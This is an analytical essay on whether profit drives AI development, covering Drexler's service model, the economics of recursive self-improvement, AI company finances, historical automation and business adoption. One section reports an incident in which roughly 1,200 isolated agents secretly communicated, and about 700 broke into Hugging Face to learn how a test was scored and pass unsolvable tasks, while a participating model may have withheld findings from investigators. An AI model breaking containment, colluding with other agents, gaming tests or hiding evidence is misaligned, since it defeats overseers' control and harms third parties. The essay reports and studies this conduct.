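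In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) objects that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a single rational mind. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) summarises Drexler's alternative as a collection of services, each of which delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. At an insurer, one service could assess damaged cars and another could look for fraud. Each could do its job far better than any person without having a plan for the company or the world. Agents would be one product among many. Drexler doesn't dismiss the danger from them, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that its importance is "assumed, not debated".

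AI services could probably do most of what firms pay people to do. They are less suited to making an investor as much money as possible, because that task has no natural end. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan should consider all of its owner's resources, including itself. The best plan may then be to put the tool in charge, and an owner who refuses has to accept a plan that looks worse.

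The laboratories' products in 2026 partly fit both descriptions. Coding agents plan and act over many steps, as Gwern expected. But a customer usually gives an agent a particular job and the agent stops when the job ends, which is closer to Drexler's services. This difference will matter less as the jobs get longer, because an agent that works alone for a month has to make many decisions its customer never thought about.

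### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

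Many of these agents had been working on problems that, by mistake, had no solution. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's case was unusually large, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

Developers first train a model to imitate human writing and then reward it for succeeding at difficult tasks. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, according to OpenAI's report, some training runs reinforced the agents' attempts to break out of their restrictions. But training can't have reinforced the whole plan, because the agents had not attacked Hugging Face in training. They combined habits that had worked before with a general ability to plan.

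Patel asked why the agents cared about a test, since its result would not change the model as a training result does. Cotra replied that a model that tried hard only in training would be useless to customers, so its developers would keep training until it tried hard elsewhere too. This is the closest connection between the profit motive and the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because customers pay for persistence and these agents persisted in something nobody wanted.

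Some of the agents' behaviour fits instrumental convergence. For example, they worked to get better internet access because it might be useful later. But some ended their own runs, or risked failing their own tasks, to gather information for the others. Omohundro and Bostrom can explain this only if the agents valued the group's success above their own.

The incident also complicates Drexler's proposal. Each agent had a narrow task, but an agent can spend any amount of effort on a task with no solution. A service is bounded only if something outside it enforces limits on its time and resources, and OpenAI's limits did not hold.

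It is much less clear that the agents had lasting goals. As far as anyone knows, they were trying to pass a test, and activity fell sharply once many of their runs had ended. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, who took part in the investigation, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. He adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The behaviour therefore outlasted any single agent, but each new agent could have learned it from training or from other agents' messages, without any of them planning months ahead.

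The three investigators' conclusions are tentative because they spent only six days at OpenAI and had to let AI systems read most of the records. One of those systems, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and Cotra told Patel that it would have been very hard for them to tell if it had held back the worst findings. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity and an internal OpenAI model for most of the rest. The incident is therefore better evidence about what a commercial laboratory's training can produce than about the products that customers use.

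### Whether the two causes can be kept apart

We can tell whose goals decide an outcome by imagining a change in each party's goals in turn. If the insurer decided to pay claims more generously, its goals would be deciding the outcome if the software complied, but the software's goals would be deciding it if the software carried on as before despite the change. For a few days in July, the agents' goals rather than OpenAI's decided what happened to Hugging Face.

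This test can distinguish the causes after the event, but a buyer can't use it to predict which will prevail. An agent that a firm buys to save money may keep doing so, or it may do so for years and then stop obeying. The loss of human influence described in the previous section could also come first and leave fewer people able to resist. The profit claim can be true even if companies build some unsafe software, but only if ordinary automation transforms society before any AI system is both able and inclined to take over. Which happens first depends partly on how soon AI speeds up AI research.

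### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress in AI could keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or computers. Better algorithms produce better AI, which helps to find still better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

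They estimate the first number by comparing how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so a given result takes a third of the computing power it took the year before. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the first number is about 1. The last number is about 6.5 when they measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The middle number therefore has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

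Tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about 7 points. If each point raises research output by 15 percent, those 7 points triple it, which eventually triples the efficiency of algorithms again, and the loop continues.

The real figure seems to be lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers in an Anthropic survey reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point. At that rate, the same 7 points would multiply research output by only 1.9, and each round of the loop would be weaker than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 percent is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point.

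But their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is sensitive to the other numbers. They cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. At that rate, with research effort still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point. A fourfold gain in productivity would meet that threshold, though a twofold gain still would not.

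The effect of AI on research is also probably increasing. Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next step in a research project with those of its human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better choice 50 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures suggest that an average over the past two years may understate the current effect, though neither measures how much faster research has become.

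Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if past trends continued. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given stock of computers produces on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly, because the tasks that still need people would limit progress if only efficiency improved, and the same computers would be spread across more tasks and do less of each if only capability improved.

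His central estimates pass both tests, though the one for efficiency only just passes. Doubling the total amount of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the loop needs a gain of at least 2 times. He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and the acceleration sustained itself in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability that this will happen. He also leaves out possible shortages of computers for training models and running experiments, which would make self-sustaining acceleration less likely. His result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues, because a loop that is too weak today could become strong enough as AI takes over more of the research.

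The loop might also start and then stall because AI could not improve some part of the laboratory's work. If training a model involved two equally costly processes and AI could improve only one, even making that one free would only halve the total cost. Local opposition in the United States also led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

People might not notice when AI self-improvement became self-sustaining. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this can happen before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can occur without it. If companies learn from each other's improvements, the process can become self-sustaining across the industry before it does so within any single company, so measurements from one laboratory aren't enough to tell whether this has happened.

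### Which would come first

Ordinary adoption could take decades if firms reorganise around AI as slowly as factories did around electricity. AI research could change much sooner, because it takes place in a few companies that can start using a new model on the day they finish it. In a METR study from August 2025, AI experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system would not necessarily lead to self-sustaining acceleration, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last even if AI did all the research.

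Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is likely to speed up first on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and to remain slow on messier work. Laboratories could then have superhuman AI programmers before most offices had changed much. That would be worrying, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had considerable programming skill. But controlling an economy takes more than programming, and a system that was brilliant at code but mediocre at everything else would still depend on people.

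When AI improves, more people adopt it, so its makers earn more, buy more chips and improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop is already operating within AI companies, although outside investors still fund much of the companies' spending. Weak sales would therefore tend to delay the speedup in AI research as well as the transformation of ordinary work.

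Suppose research does accelerate first, and AI makes twenty years of progress in two. If the new systems do what their owners ask, insurers and hospitals will simply get cheaper automation sooner. But rapid progress would also make a takeover more likely, because developers would have much less time to find out what they had trained and correct it.

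## Whether profit is what drives AI development

The profit motive alone can make AI automation transform society only if building automation software is profitable. It may not be, because people who develop new technologies usually keep very little of the value they create.

### How little innovators keep

The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises his method. When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, either its profits rise or its customers pay less, so changes in profits and prices show who gained. Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk, which he called Schumpeterian profits after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

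Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep 7 percent of the benefit in the first year, and that this profit then shrinks by 20 percent a year as patents expire and rivals copy or improve on the idea. Suppose an innovation is worth 100 dollars a year to society indefinitely. The innovator earns 7 dollars in the first year, 5.60 in the second and about 4.50 in the third. If a dollar next year is worth 9 percent less than a dollar now, the innovator's total income is worth about 26 dollars today and the total benefit about 1,200, which gives Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep 2.2 percent of the benefit. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the benefit.

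A small share of the benefits can still pay for a large technology. The 2.2 percent that companies keep comes on top of the normal return on their investment, so a company could recover the cost of its data centres plus that return and still keep almost none of the benefit. If AI produced benefits worth 100 trillion dollars, a 2.2 percent share would be 2.2 trillion dollars. The share also varies between industries. Drug companies with strong patents keep much more than weather forecasters, whose knowledge is public.

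Investors can badly misjudge how much of an innovation's benefit companies will keep. Nordhaus calculated that faster productivity growth in computing and telecommunications would have justified a 6 trillion dollar rise in those companies' value if they had kept 90 percent of the benefit. Their value rose by about that much between 1995 and 2000. His own estimates of what innovators keep would have justified a rise of only 400 billion dollars. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) discusses his suggestion that innovators accept such a small share because they are too optimistic.

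Such optimism is still a profit motive, since the investors hope to earn money. It can also leave something useful behind, as the telecommunications boom left fibre-optic cables that other companies later used cheaply. But investors will eventually stop investing if they keep losing money.

### What the builders earn and spend

The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at a yearly rate, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. American rules require an audit of the annual figure but not the quarterly one.

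OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, gives its annualised revenue, which combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent use. This figure measures the current pace of sales rather than money received. The only source for OpenAI's cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds income, is a report from The Information, relayed in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

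| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts, audited |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company filing, quarterly |
| Anthropic's operating loss, July to September 2026 | $567 million | Company filing, quarterly |
| Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments | $895.4 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion | Stated by its finance chief |
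| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's computing commitments to the end of the decade | About $750 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI's cash burn, 2026 and 2027 | $45 billion and $40 billion | Projections from unnamed sources |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of 104 billion dollars for the first nine months of 2026, but this is a poor measure of whether its business makes money. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), 72.4 billion of the 80.7 billion it lost in the first half came from changes in the value of financial instruments such as notes that convert into shares. The shares it owed the holders became more valuable as the company did, but it paid out no cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the blogger Mowshowitz, puts its cash flow for the same half-year at a positive 3.9 billion.

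Anthropic made an operating profit of 974 million dollars in the second quarter and an operating loss of 567 million in the third. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to 5 billion dollars of computing capacity that the company secured at short notice, at much higher prices than under long contracts. So the company roughly covered its running costs, including research, while growing very fast.

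The commitments are much larger. Anthropic owes 69.8 billion dollars within 12 months, excluding staff pay, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The 447.5 billion it expects to incur by the end of 2030 averages about 105 billion a year, and sales would have to grow by more than half to match that. Sales grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Anthropic can afford to wait for a while, because it had 131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected to receive another 79.4 billion from the share sale.

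OpenAI is in a weaker position. It says it had more than 130 billion dollars at the end of September, enough to cover the projected losses through 2027. But the projections assume that revenue triples to 105 billion in 2027, and its sales barely grew in October and November. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that November sales were nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal outlook.

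Much of the remaining money comes from companies with other profitable businesses. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about 725 billion dollars of capital spending for the year, most of which they can fund from advertising, shopping and cloud services. But they increasingly need outside money. The Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide selloff in technology shares as investors doubted that spending on data centres would pay off quickly, while Meta sought to raise up to 95 billion dollars by selling shares.

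Nordhaus's figure gives an idea of what investors expect. Anthropic was worth about 1.5 trillion dollars at its offer price, and OpenAI's latest financing valued it at 1.25 trillion. If those values came entirely from the 2.2 percent that innovators keep, the total benefit of the two companies' work would have to be worth 125 trillion dollars today. At the same 9 percent, that is around 11 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of world output. The benefit needed is smaller than this, because part of each company's value is cash and the normal return on its investments. Even so, investors must expect either very large effects on the economy or a much larger share for these two companies than innovators usually get, and they could be wrong, as they were in 2000.

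### Falling prices and free rivals

An AI company's share depends on how quickly its rivals catch up. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from 20 dollars per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Some of this fall came from better chips and smaller models, which also reduced sellers' costs, so that part need not have hurt their margins.

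Competition hurts AI developers. Several companies, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computers can run the models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. A developer that spends 1 billion dollars on a model and can charge a premium for only three months has to earn 333 million dollars a month above its running costs to recover that spending. By Nordhaus's arithmetic, even a developer that initially kept half the benefit of each model would keep only about 1 percent overall if its advantage lasted three months on average.

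Rivals can also train their own models on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation. Asianet Newsable points out that this brings Anthropic revenue, because the rivals pay for the answers. It presumably also helps the rivals catch up.

So far, though, customers have not treated a model that is a few months old as a full substitute for the best one. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. They may be paying for reliability, support or security as well as ability.

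This preference makes revenue depend on staying ahead of rivals. The Journal's sources blame OpenAI's weak autumn largely on the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to speed up AI development. Competition therefore reduces the profit on each model and forces companies to spend more on the next.

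When competition pushes down the price of AI, firms that use it gain most of what the builders lose. In an earlier example, a vendor charges an insurer 2.85 dollars a case for software that costs 10 cents to run. If a rival offers an open-weight model that does the job equally well, the price will fall towards 10 cents, and the insurer can then save money by automating enquiries that a person handles for 1 dollar each. The builders may still do well if use grows enough. After a 90 percent price cut, a twentyfold increase in use doubles revenue, although it also raises computing costs.

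If low margins drove investors away, firms could keep adopting the models already published. The transformation would then have to come from what AI could already do when the funding ended.

### How a profit-seeking company would set its price

A company with no close rivals faces a different choice. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, ask what it would charge for AI that can do all the work of an occupation on its own. They start from Lerner's rule, a standard result in economics:

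(price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ ε

Here cost means the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If ε is 3, a third of the price is profit, so something that costs 50 dollars to supply sells for 75.

Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI can do each for half of what workers cost. If a unit of work costs 100 dollars when people do it and 50 when AI does it, the company at first charges 66 dollars, about 32 percent above its cost. It can't charge 75, because workers are still competing for the same jobs. Workers' pay per unit also falls to 66, since their work and the AI's are identical in the model. Workers then leave the occupation at 4 percent a year, and as they go, the company can raise its price towards 75.

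A company that also cared about the public would charge less than one that cared only about profit. In the paper's example, a company willing to give up 1 dollar of profit for 2 dollars of benefit to the economy would set its price about 15 percent above cost at first and 20 percent above cost in the long run. Its AI would do more of the work and push wages down further, but buyers would gain more than workers lost. A company would charge more than a pure profit-seeker only if its main concern besides profit was to avoid disrupting jobs, and only until workers had moved to other work.

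The profit motive can slow automation when a single company controls the technology. With several competing suppliers, the price falls towards cost and firms automate more. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that taxing AI to protect workers could be a mistake, because a seller with market power already restricts its use.

The calculation leaves out the cost of developing the AI. A company that sold at 50 dollars could cover the cost of running its computers but would never recover what it spent on research. If competition were strong enough to spread AI as widely as possible, nobody would profit from paying for the next model, so governments or donors would have to fund it. The percentages also depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check for AI, such as the value of 3 for ε.

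### Motives other than profit

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory with 1 billion dollars in pledged donations, of which it says it received about 130 million. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions for computing, so they set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest backers. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025. The founders started OpenAI to benefit humanity, but they could not raise enough money for large models on that basis alone.

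Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single share, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Public shareholders could not force the company to maximise profit even if they all voted together. The founders can therefore put their mission first, but this doesn't show that they will. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2026) that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center".

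A sense of mission and the profit motive can also lead to the same action, since people who believe AI will cure diseases and people who hope to sell it both want to build it quickly. Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) says that fame partly makes up for the small financial reward of a new idea. Researchers who want recognition or hope to make an important discovery may accept lower pay, which makes development cheaper for investors.

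Publicly funded research was more clearly necessary. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, supported Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio in their work on neural networks, the method behind today's AI. Few companies were interested. In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained on two Nvidia graphics cards, and Google soon hired them. Profit had contributed too, since Nvidia had developed the cards for video games, though without this result in mind.

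Nordhaus's figures may explain why companies had left the research to others. Anyone can use a published idea about how to train networks, so a firm that paid for the research in 2004 would have earned little from it. Without public money the work might still have happened, perhaps once computing became cheap enough for hobbyists or companies with money to spare, but probably years later.

Rivalry between states has led governments both to support and to restrict the AI industry. The United States set aside 39 billion dollars in 2022 to subsidise chip factories, partly to depend less on Asia. Anthropic's commitments alone are more than 20 times as large. Also in 2022, the American government began to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which cost Nvidia revenue and gave Chinese companies a reason to develop their own. Governments may influence the pace of AI development more by not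 regulating it, since officials who fear falling behind a rival are reluctant to impose rules.

Mission-driven laboratories probably also sped up AI development. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and Google had built chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had held them back partly because it feared for its reputation, and with a large search business, it had more to lose from an unreliable chatbot than a small laboratory did. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited another year or two, though some other start-up could have pushed it to act sooner.

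Profit alone therefore does not explain how AI reached its present state, but there is better evidence that it can drive further development. The people who bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in November had no control over its mission and no promise of a dividend, so most of them presumably hoped the shares would gain value. If everyone at the leading laboratories lost their sense of mission tomorrow, the laboratories would still have customers, investors and rivals.

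### The spinning jenny

Historians have had a similar argument about the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen thinks it began in Britain because machines that saved labour were profitable there and unprofitable elsewhere. His best-known evidence is the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves invented in Lancashire in the 1760s. It let one person spin many threads at once. In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2009), Allen calculated the return on buying one as 38 percent a year in Britain, 2.5 percent in France and minus 5.2 percent in India.

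Allen's calculation uses the same cost rule as the task model. A jenny cost about 70 shillings in England, or 134 days of a woman spinner's earnings at 6.25 pence a day. In France it cost 140 livres, or 311 days' earnings. Allen assumed that a woman spinning part-time at home worked the equivalent of about 100 full days a year, and that a jenny cut her working time to a third. He also assumed that the machine lasted ten years and that repairs cost a tenth of its price each year. In England the 67 days saved were worth about 35 shillings a year. After 7 shillings for repairs, the jenny paid for itself in two and a half years. In France it took almost nine years, so buying one was hardly worthwhile.

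On this account, the profit motive drove automation only where wages were high. The same would apply to AI. A tool that costs 2,000 dollars a year and saves a tenth of a programmer's time is a bargain where programmers earn 150,000 dollars a year, but it only breaks even where they earn 20,000.

Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider challenged Allen's wage figures in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019). They collected records of what women and children earned from spinning between the late sixteenth and early nineteenth centuries. They found that spinning was widespread and badly paid, and that pay rose little before the machines arrived. They argue that something other than high wages must explain mechanisation. Allen has disputed their reading of the evidence.

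His argument partly survives if English spinners earned less. At 4 pence a day instead of 6.25, the return by his method falls from 38 percent to about 17 percent, still far above the French figure. Pay would have to fall to 2.7 pence to bring the return down to 2.5 percent. So the jenny could have been worth buying in England even if spinners were poor, but lower wages make it harder to say that unusually high wages caused people to invent it.

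The assumption about working hours matters more. Ugo Gragnolati, Daniele Moschella and Emanuele Pugliese pointed out in 2011 that a spinner with a jenny could work as long as before and sell more yarn. If the French spinner in Allen's example did this and the price of yarn didn't fall, she would gain the equivalent of 200 days' earnings a year instead of 67, and the jenny would pay for itself in less than two years. Profit would then have favoured the jenny in France too, so it couldn't explain why Britain adopted the jenny so much sooner.

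Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, gives more weight to knowledge and culture. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he argues that European scholars built a tradition of sharing and testing discoveries and expecting that knowledge could improve ordinary life. People had wanted to make money for thousands of years without producing lasting growth. In Mokyr's view, lasting growth became possible only once people understood enough about why techniques worked to keep improving them, and once craftsmen could build what inventors imagined.

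Some regional evidence supports Mokyr. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023), he, Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda compared English counties and found that industry grew most where wages had been low and mechanical skills high. This counts somewhat against Allen's theory, but his theory compares countries rather than counties. A manufacturer could choose Lancashire over London for its cheaper labour and still want labour-saving machines.

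Profit still mattered, since manufacturers bought the machines to make money. The disagreement is about what made profitable machines available. The history of AI looks similar, with a long period of open and mostly unprofitable research before companies began to spend heavily. But in future, companies could pay for most of the research themselves, and perhaps automate it. If that works, the pursuit of profit would produce the knowledge as well as the machines, which it did not do in the eighteenth century.

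### Pauses, accords and laws

In 2026 several AI companies paused some of their work, which they should have been unwilling to do if profit is what drives AI development. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, after another incident, OpenAI paused more of its work with its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in tests. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

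A company that cared only about profit might have done the same. OpenAI's annualised revenue of 50 billion dollars is about 4.2 billion a month. If a new model would raise sales by a fifth, a month's delay would cost around 830 million. If releasing it at once carried a 1 percent chance of a disaster that wiped 100 billion off the company's value, the expected loss would be 1 billion, so waiting would be more profitable. Car makers recall faulty cars for similar reasons.

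The pauses were also short. By the end of November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2. A company that gave up a large amount of money for a long time while its rivals carried on would be better evidence of restraint. Amodei has promised something close to this. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe and that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow development unless the whole industry does.

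An industry-wide slowdown would cost each company much less than slowing down alone, because companies would not lose customers to each other. It could even be profitable. If every leading laboratory released models half as often, each model would earn money for longer and spending on the next one would come later. Lehr and Restrepo's monopolist gains in a similar way by restricting supply. The benefit would disappear if the makers of open-weight models did not join in, since they would catch up sooner.

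The agreements and laws so far require little of AI companies. On 29 September Donald Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it, and the Associated Press described it as an arrangement for the firms to police themselves. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It can fine them up to 1 million dollars per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has the most extensive rules, but in July it postponed its requirements for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

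Rules like these may protect profits more than they limit them. A hospital or an insurer is more willing to buy AI when someone has audited the seller, and a safety report that costs 5 million dollars to prepare is a minor expense for Anthropic but a serious one for a small competitor. A law would restrain the profit motive if it capped the computing power that companies may use for training, or made them pay for all the damage their systems cause. The American measures do neither, so a developer can comply with them and still build whatever it expects to sell.

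## What firms that use AI have gained so far

AI developers can sell software for a while to customers who only hope to gain from it, but in the long run the software has to be profitable for the firms that use it. The number of firms using AI doesn't show whether it is profitable for them, because a firm that uses AI may not produce more, and even if it does, it may not earn more.

### How many firms use AI

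The Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share that had ranged from 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026, while the share that expected to be using it within six months ranged from 20 to 23 percent.

The Census Bureau's figure for business AI adoption was only about 9 percent in mid-2025, but most of the increase since then comes from a change in the survey question. The Bureau used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and since November 2025 has asked about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used AI only to write its advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Measured adoption nearly doubled, to 18 percent, when the wording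 changed, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*.

The survey counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the same survey, finds that the 18 percent of firms using AI around the turn of the year employed 32 percent of workers, which makes them about twice as large as the others on average. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 percent used AI. But a bank with 10,000 employees counts as a user even if only its sales team has tried AI, and the paper reports that 57 percent of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions.

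The consultancy McKinsey gets a much higher figure. ICT Business' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that almost nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. McKinsey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June, and IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that 36 percent came from people at organisations with more than 1 billion dollars in annual revenue. Most businesses are far smaller, and people who use AI at work may also be more willing to answer a survey about it, so the Census figure is the better guide to how far AI has spread.

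McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of survey respondents from large organisations were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. This fits the earlier point that fixed costs favour large firms. Even so, the use of agents is uneven. IDM puts the share of all respondents scaling agents at 12 percent in IT and only 3 percent in manufacturing.

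### Whether it shows in profits

AI has not yet increased earnings at most organisations in McKinsey's survey, according to FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026*. Yet 80 percent of respondents said AI had improved individual productivity, and most organisations planned to invest more. These are respondents' impressions rather than audited figures, but they suggest that many firms benefit from AI in ways that don't increase their earnings.

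One explanation is that firms save time without saving money. If AI saves an insurer's claims handlers half an hour a day each, but the insurer keeps them all and settles the same number of claims, its wage bill doesn't change. The handlers may do more careful work or have an easier day. The insurer earns more only if it hires fewer people or gives its handlers other work that customers will pay for.

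Competition could also keep a real gain from showing up in profits. The insurer in the first section saved 2,000 dollars a day when software cut the cost of a case from 3 dollars to 1. If no other insurer has the software, the whole saving is extra profit. If every insurer buys it and cuts its price by 2 dollars a case, profits return to where they started and customers get the whole saving. No insurer would then report higher earnings because of AI, but one that gave up the software would earn 2,000 dollars a day less.

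The profit motive depends on how much more a firm would earn with AI than without it, and that difference can be large even when no firm's profit rises. Flat earnings are therefore only weak evidence against the second condition, that using the software pays. Costs per case or per product would be better evidence, but McKinsey's headline figures don't include them. Firms' plans to buy more AI mildly support the claim that the profit motive is enough, though some may be buying because their rivals do.

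### From more code to more software

Programming is a good place to look for gains, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 programmers at a company that sells customer-support software, from January 2024 to April 2026. Programmers submit changes to shared code as "pull requests", and colleagues usually review the changes before adding them. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company gave engineers AI tools without limits on use.

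The company reached the goal after ten months. The average active programmer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. To separate AI's effect from other changes, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI, using programmers whose AI use did not change in the same months as a control group. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 percent by April 2026. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with programmers who had not yet adopted AI, put the average effect at 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows as people use the tools more.

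Older AI tools helped programmers much less. A study described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* found that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, and that only experienced programmers had gained. In a randomised trial with tools from early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI.

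The median pull request at He and colleagues' company grew from 35 lines to 61, so the programmers did not just split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

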